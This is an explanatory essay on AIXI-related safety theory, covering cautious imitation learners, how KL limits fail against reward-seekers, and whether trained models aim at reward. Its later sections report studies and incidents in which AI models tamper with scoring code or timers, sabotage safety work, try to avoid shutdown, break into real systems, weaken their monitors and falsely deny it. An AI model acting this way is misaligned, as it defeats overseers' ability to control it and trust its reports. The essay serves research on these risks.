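Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that acts on its own only to the extent that its leading models of a person agree. It starts with a list of models, each with a probability, and updates those probabilities whenever it sees the person act. A model counts as leading if its probability is at least a small fraction, α, of the combined probability of itself and all the models ranked above it. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any leading model gives it. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the person to choose instead.

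Suppose an office assistant has two leading models of its employer.

| Action | Model A | Model B | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the message | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Leave it for later | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Delete it | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Ask the employer | – | – | 0.2 |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator that trusted both models equally would delete the message 10% of the time. This one never deletes it without asking.

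The rule also offers some protection against Christiano's inhabitants, because a single honest model among the leaders can block their action. If their program is 1,000 times as likely as the honest one, the honest one still counts as a leader when α is 1 in 10,000, and the imitator asks for help when the two disagree.

Earlier theorems about imitation assumed that the learner could start again after a mistake. This imitator cannot. It provably asks the person for help less and less often, and the true model very probably always stays among the models it ranks highest. The chance of this is at least 99% if α is a hundredth of the true model's starting probability. Events that would be extremely unlikely with the person in charge then stay unlikely with the imitator in charge, though the bound on their probability is much looser.

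They tested the imitator on a simulated travel agent who chooses restaurants for three clients, each of whom leaves if the choices stop matching their tastes. The imitator began with about half a million models of the agent. Over 32,768 steps, which would include about 12,300 client requests, it asked for help 487 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs.

The proof assumes that one of the models of the person is exactly right, which is unrealistic. Its bound on the number of requests for help is also weak. If the right model starts with a probability of one in a million and α is a hundredth of that, the theorem doesn't rule out 10^31 requests. Watching the person for a long time first would usually improve the bound by raising the right model's probability.

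An imitator also has a commercial drawback, since it is designed only to match the person it copies. Developers who want better performance than that usually add training on reward.

### Adding reward to an imitator

Developers of language models first train a network to predict human text. They then train it to earn reward, for example from a program that scores its answers, and limit how far it may drift from the original predictor. A common measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how much evidence, on average, the new system's behaviour gives that it came from the new system and not from the predictor. If the new system always does something that the predictor would do one time in 1,024, the divergence is 10 bits. The limit rules out anything to which the predictor assigns zero probability, because the divergence would be infinite.

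In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues showed that this limit can fail when the predictor is a Bayesian imitator. In an unfamiliar situation, the imitator must assign some probability to actions the person would never take, because it has too little data to rule them out. A reward-seeking agent can pick out those actions and take them every time. The imitator has particular difficulty ruling out behaviour that is simple to describe, such as finding the plan with the most reward and following it.

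Their proof pairs every model of the person with a second model that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, then maximises reward. The second model's program is slightly longer because it has to describe the event, the reward and the search for a plan. If this takes 50 extra bits, the second model has at least 2^(−50) times the original's weight, and no data from before the event can reduce that ratio. A reward-seeker can therefore wait for the event and then copy the second model, with a total penalty of at most 50 bits for the rest of its life. The cautious agent in Cohen and Hutter's 2020 paper was safe because it allowed for many possible outcomes after a new event, and some explanation always predicted disaster. Here, allowing for many possible outcomes is what lets the reward-seeker stop acting like the person after the event.

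More training data help surprisingly little. As the data grow, the simplest events are no longer new, so the twin's program has to describe a more complicated one. But the length of the shortest description of an event that is still new grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. Developers of self-driving cars have a similar problem, since new road conditions keep turning up however much data they collect.

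Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an openly available language model that predicts text. One copy played a student in a conversation. They trained another to play the teacher, with more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. The teacher could diverge from the original model by at most about 14 bits over the whole conversation in some runs and 29 bits in others.

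With an allowance of 29 bits, the teacher learned to send empty replies. The student then did the same, and each empty reply scored a neutral 0.5. The teacher used much of its allowance on its first few empty replies. Later ones used little, because a model that predicts text assigns a high probability to a pattern continuing. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit more replies into the conversation. With 14 bits, it sent empty replies only part of the time. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the original model's conversations to those of the 29-bit teacher in 89% of comparisons.

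An allowance of 14 bits permits behaviour that the original model would show in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly meet a remark like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the trained teacher stayed close to the imitator but moved much further from the people the imitator was copying. The experiment supports the idea that a reward-seeker can exploit simple behaviour that an imitator hasn't ruled out. However, the behaviour it produced was rude rather than dangerous, and it didn't test whether plans for seizing power are simple in this sense.

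They propose measuring drift from the imitator that asks for help. As long as the true model is among its leading models, that imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would, so a system that stays close to the imitator stays at least as close to the person. They summarise this as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". The resulting system sometimes has no permitted action and must wait for a person. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator for a large language model, and a handful of models might all miss the same danger.

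When a language model has had both kinds of training, Cohen and Hutter's case for safety therefore covers only the first. After training on reward, the model might do something no person would do, because reward can favour any action to which the predictor gave any probability at all. The limit is weaker for long tasks. An average drift of 0.01 bits per word adds up to 1,000 bits over 100,000 words, which is 20 times what the twin in the example needs. However, the theorem applies only if the system is clever enough to find a harmful plan and that plan would increase its reward.

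Cohen and Hutter want regulators to treat imitators more lightly than agents that plan far ahead for reward, so that disputes over safer systems don't delay restrictions on the dangerous ones. To apply such a rule, a regulator would need to know how much a model was trained on reward after it learned to imitate, and how long the tasks in that training were. Exempting every model that began by predicting human text would exempt many of the systems the restrictions are meant to cover.

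## How far today's AI systems resemble AIXI

AIXI predicts by considering every program, plans by considering every future, and has reward as its only goal. A real system can resemble it in only one of these respects, and most of the arguments about danger depend on all three.

### Programs built from the equation

The programs most similar to AIXI are those that researchers derived directly from its equation. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng, Hutter and colleagues, 2009) describes the first practical one, MC-AIXI-CTW. It keeps the structure of the equation but replaces the two parts that need unlimited computation.

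For prediction, it uses context trees instead of arbitrary programs. A context tree predicts the next bit from the last few bits. A tree that uses only the last bit keeps two tallies, one of what has followed a 0 and one of what has followed a 1. Half a count is added for each possible next bit, so that no probability is ever exactly 0 or 1. If a 1 has been followed by another 1 in nine cases out of ten, the tree therefore gives the next 1 a probability of 9.5/11, or 86%. Context-tree weighting averages the predictions of all such trees up to a chosen depth. Its prior penalises large trees, as *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) points out, so tree size takes the place of program length. With a depth limit of two bits or more, a tree that uses no earlier bits has a weight of 1/2, and one that uses only the last bit has a weight of 1/8. At a depth of ten there are more than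 2^512 trees, but a mathematical shortcut averages over all of them with about ten small updates per bit.

To plan, the program simulates a sample of possible futures and runs more simulations of the promising ones. In its version of Pac-Man, one action and the resulting percept take 26 bits, so a full search four steps ahead would cover up to 2^104 futures, or about 2 × 10^31, while the program simulated 500.

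Veness and colleagues tested their approximation of AIXI on nine small games, and it came close to the best possible play on eight of them. It learned a three-card version of poker well enough to win an average of about 1/18 of a chip per round, the most possible against that opponent, though this took five million steps. Noughts and crosses took half a million steps of experience and four seconds of search per move. The ninth game was Pac-Man with most of the maze hidden. The program learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

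These results showed that the equation could guide a working design, but they are poor evidence about how a powerful version would behave. The program looked between two and twelve steps ahead, which is too short a horizon for AIXI's built-in exploration to work properly, so its designers had to make it try random actions. Veness and colleagues also thought it unrealistic to expect the program to cope with real images or sound. A program that can't interpret camera images can't infer that its reward comes through the camera, and it has little to gain from finding out if it looks at most twelve steps ahead.

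### Learners without a model of the world

Many practical reinforcement learners are "model-free", meaning that they learn directly how much reward tends to follow each action, without predicting what the world will do. Until 2026, every agent with a proof of optimality in general environments kept an explicit model of its environment, so it was unclear whether the theory applied to model-free agents. AIQI, which Kim and Lee proved near-optimal, was the first model-free agent with such a proof.

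The main technical difficulty was the delay in learning how much reward an action brought. If reward is counted over ten steps, the agent has to wait ten steps for the total, and it takes other actions in the meantime. AIQI therefore uses several predictors in turn. With ten predictors, each one makes a prediction every tenth step, so the total for its last prediction is known before it makes the next one.

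AIQI does worse than AIXI when it has to learn from someone else's behaviour. Kim and Lee show this with a game played in rounds. In a simple version, a player who presses button 1 at every step of a round earns 1 at the end. A player who starts with button 1 and then presses anything else earns nothing, and a player who starts with another button earns 0.2. Suppose the agent watches a player who, after starting with button 1, completes the sequence only 10% of the time. AIQI learns that starting with button 1 earns 0.1 on average, so it starts with another button for 0.2. AIXI can learn the rules of the game from the same record, work out that it could complete the sequence itself, and earn 1.

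The same difference matters for reward tampering. In Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument, the agent forms two explanations of where its reward comes from and tests them. AIQI forms no such explanations, and would learn to tamper if its random actions sometimes led to tampering and more reward followed. Suppose tampering takes a sequence of ten particular actions, none of which AIQI would otherwise choose, and at each step it has a 1% chance of acting at random among four options. The chance of completing the sequence on a given attempt is about 1 in 10^26. Kim and Lee's theorem guarantees that AIQI eventually gets close to the best available reward, but doesn't specify how long that takes.

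An agent without an explicit world model is therefore not guaranteed to be safe, though it may lack the foresight that makes AIXI alarming. It may still have some of that foresight, because a network that predicts reward well in many situations could contain something like a world model that nobody built into it. AIQI itself is no more practical than AIXI, because the known way to meet the main assumption of its proof uses a reflective oracle.

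### Language models as compressors

Language models resemble AIXI's predictor more than its planner. Any system that assigns probabilities to the next symbol can compress data with arithmetic coding, which uses about one bit for a symbol given a probability of 1/2 and about ten bits for one given a probability of 1/1,024. Training a language model to assign high probabilities to human text therefore trains it to compress that text. Solomonoff's predictor is the ideal compressor in the same sense.

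*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023), co-authored by Hutter, Orseau and Veness, measured how well language models do this. It used Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) trained mainly on text. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

| Compressor | Wikipedia text | Image patches | Recorded speech |
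|---|---|---|---|
| gzip, a common general-purpose program | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| LZMA2, a stronger one | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 |
| Small network trained only on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |

Chinchilla also beat PNG, a format designed for images, which compressed the images to 58.5% of their original size, and FLAC, designed for sound, which compressed the speech to 30.3%. The paper's abstract gives even better figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech. The small network more than doubled the size of the images and speech, so being a neural network isn't enough to make a predictor general.

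These percentages leave out the size of the model. Chinchilla's parameters take up 140 gigabytes and each dataset was one gigabyte, so a compressed file that included the model would be about 140 times as large as the original. At the compression rates in the table, Chinchilla would need to compress more than 580 gigabytes of text before it saved space compared with gzip. Solomonoff's weights depend on program length, and Chinchilla is an extremely long program if its parameters are counted. But one can also describe a model by the short script that trains it, and Delétang and colleagues note that this way of counting favours large networks.

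In a DeepMind follow-up, *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) looked for models small enough to compress data competitively even when their own size is counted. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on 165 gigabytes of text, images or sound, and on mixtures of these. They found that small models could learn several kinds of data at once but, unlike large models such as Chinchilla, generally did poorly on kinds they had not seen in training.

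### Training networks towards Solomonoff's method

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried to teach neural networks Solomonoff's method more directly. They generated random programs in a tiny programming language, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained networks to predict the output. In principle, a large enough network trained perfectly on enough of these outputs would learn to make Solomonoff's predictions, apart from the limits on program length and running time.

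The largest transformer matched the best possible predictor on data from random context trees, for which the optimum is known. Nobody can compute the optimum for the outputs of random programs, but all the networks did better than a rough benchmark based on the length of each program. They also became slightly more accurate at tasks they hadn't trained on, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. But the transformers were trained on sequences of 256 symbols and failed on sequences of 1,024. An older type of network did better on the longer sequences.

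Later work suggests this failure isn't permanent. *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (2026) describes a transformer that learned to run programs step by step, while an outside procedure managed what stayed in its context. It made no errors on programs written by people, even when the record of their steps was up to 60 times longer than any in training. But the transformer was given each program and had to work out what it does, which is much easier than working back from the output to the program, as Solomonoff's method must.

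Grau-Moya and colleagues say that one could see language models' ability to pick up new tasks from a few examples as "a sign of a rough approximation of Solomonoff induction". Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) develop this view in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, arguing that training on many kinds of text teaches a network to work out its current task from the text it is given, much as one would using Bayes' rule. Wan and Mei (2025) go further in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, arguing that ordinary training approximates Solomonoff's prior. But a later version of their argument assumes that the prior a model has learned is already close to Solomonoff's, which is most of what they set out to show.

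Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) dispute this in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. They tested how well 26 versions of language models predicted streams of digits produced by small programs, and compared them with a simple method that only counts how often each digit has appeared. A mixture of hypotheses that gives this method a weight of 1/10 can fall at most 3.32 bits behind it, however long the stream, because 2^3.32 is about 10. After 24 digits, the best model was 4.5 bits behind, the middle one 36.5 and the worst 128.

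A Solomonoff predictor might give the counting method a smaller weight than 1/10, so missing that limit proves little. Over 256 digits, the three best models settled at 7 to 13 bits behind the counting method, which would fit a mixture that gives it a weight between about 1/100 and 1/8,000. Other models kept falling further behind, which no mixture that includes the counting method can do. Larger models were not clearly closer to Solomonoff's method. Zenil and colleagues exempt the newest systems, including Fable and Astra, from part of their criticism because they think these systems also build and test explicit programs.

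An approximation that is very good on average may still predict badly in worlds that matter. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) considers a predictor whose total score, in a weighted average over all worlds, is only slightly worse than the ideal. Suppose the shortfall is a thousandth of a bit, and some world starts with a sequence that has a probability of one in 2^20, or about one in a million. The predictor could toss a coin for its next 1,048 predictions in that world without exceeding the shortfall, since each toss loses at most one bit and counts for only about a millionth of that in the average. Li and Teng proved that errors of this size can occur in infinitely many worlds while the average extra error stays small.

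Their result helps explain how a model can do well on benchmarks and badly in unusual situations. It also limits what good average prediction can show about safety, because the first real chance to seize control of a reward channel would be an unusual situation. Solomonoff's convergence theorem doesn't guarantee that transformers will predict well in such situations, because they have no general mathematical equivalence with his predictor, as *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) points out.

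Language models are thus general predictors with some of the behaviour that Solomonoff's theory describes, but nobody has shown how closely they match it. None of these experiments shows what goals, if any, a model has. A perfect predictor with no planner and no reward would predict as well as AIXI but would not act to maximise reward.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

Unlike AIXI, whose equation includes its goal, a trained network has no explicitly written goal. When developers train a language model on reward, the training procedure uses the reward to adjust the network's parameters. This doesn't settle whether the finished network aims at reward.

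Alex Turner, a safety researcher, argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that a system trained with rewards won't seek reward by default. He describes a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computation led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot would have no reason to press the button itself, even if it worked out that doing so would make it press the button more often. AIXI would reach for a button it had never touched, because it can foresee that pressing it would bring reward.

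Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave the main reason to expect the opposite in *Without Specific Countermeasures, the Easiest Path to Transformative AI Likely Leads to AI Takeover* (2022). Human graders make mistakes, and a model that works out what they will reward can score higher than one that does what they intended. Suppose that in 5% of tasks a flaw in the grading gives a cheat full marks, while honest work earns half marks. If full marks are 1, a model that cheats on those tasks and does equally well on the rest scores 0.025 more on average than an honest one. Training favors cheating for as long as the flaw remains.

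Cotra's argument shows that training favours cheating wherever cheating earns more reward. A model that cheats might have learned a separate trick for each flaw it can exploit, or it might have a general aim of scoring well. Both would earn the same reward in training, so reward alone can't select between them. But the general aim would also work immediately on new kinds of flaw, so training on a wide variety of tasks should favour it more than training on a few.

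Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model trained to exploit some flaws in its reward would also exploit a new one. The researchers trained a model on a series of tasks it could game, first by flattery and later by falsifying a checklist. They then gave it access, for the first time, to a copy of the code that calculated its reward. It rewrote the code to raise its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 700. A model without the special training never did so in 100,000 trials, so some of what the first model had learned evidently carried over to tampering. But an agent like AIXI would have rewritten the code nearly every time, once it understood what the code did and saw no risk in changing it.

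### Models that exploit their scoring

In 2025 the evaluation organisation METR reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that new models often cheated on its programming tests. Asked to make a program run faster, a model might tamper with the timer. OpenAI's o3 cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at one set of research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts at another set of mostly simpler ones. In the first set, the models could generally see the code that scored them. When METR asked o3 whether its cheating was what the user wanted, o3 answered no.

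This looks more like reward-seeking than over-persistence, because o3 abandoned the intended task to raise its score. But the resemblance to AIXI is limited. Nobody was training o3 during these tests, so a high score brought it no reward, and it was apparently following a habit from its training. It also cheated far less when it couldn't see the scoring code, whereas an agent maximising its score would have had a reason to look for that code.

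*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) examined how such a habit affects the rest of a model's behaviour. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to imitate about a thousand examples of harmless cheating, such as stuffing a poem with the keywords a grader was counting. The trained model preferred graders who knew less, and wrote itself a reward function that gave it high marks when it had the chance. Both behaviours fit a reward-seeker well, but the model also talked about setting up a dictatorship and tried to avoid being shut down. The talk of dictatorship brought no marks, so it fits neither reward-seeking nor persistence. It looks more as if the model had learned to play a character who cheats, with the other traits such characters have in human writing.

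*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) reports stronger evidence for that explanation from another Anthropic experiment. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's training that allowed those cheats. When the model learned to cheat, it also became more willing to cooperate with malicious users. When asked to help with code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases.

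They then repeated the training and changed only one thing, telling the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated almost every time and collected the reward, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. If a desire for reward had caused the wider misbehaviour, the instruction should have made little difference, because it left the reward unchanged. The result supports Turner's view that reward shapes a system through what it strengthens. What it strengthens seems to depend on how the model interprets its own actions. This fits neither an AIXI-like agent, whose goal no instruction can alter, nor simple persistence. A model that sabotages safety work is dangerous whatever its motive, so the result is hardly reassuring.

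### Incidents outside the laboratory

In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned. It said the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

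Over-persistence best describes these cases. The models continued their tasks when they should have stopped, and Anthropic's account doesn't describe them turning from the task to their own scoring. A reward-seeker that believed it was in a test might also have continued, because finishing the task would earn a good score, and the harm to outsiders would have been the same. The lack of concealment doesn't rule out reward-seeking, since a model that thinks it is doing what its testers want has nothing to hide.

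OpenAI's account the following month is harder to classify. ABC News reported in October 2026 that the company had described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitored them. One of the agents falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be a "benign" kind of over-persistence, in which an agent removes whatever blocks its task, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

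The theory predicts that an agent will interfere with monitors if it expects them to reduce its future reward. But an agent with almost any other goal might do the same if the monitors got in its way, so the interference is only weak evidence that the goal is reward. The false denial fits persistence less well, because lying about a finished step doesn't obviously help with the task. It could come from training in which admitting a fault lowered the agent's score, or it could be an ordinary false statement like those language models often make about their own actions. To tell these explanations apart, investigators would need to know whether the agent behaves the same way when the monitoring doesn't slow it down and when nobody is grading its answer.
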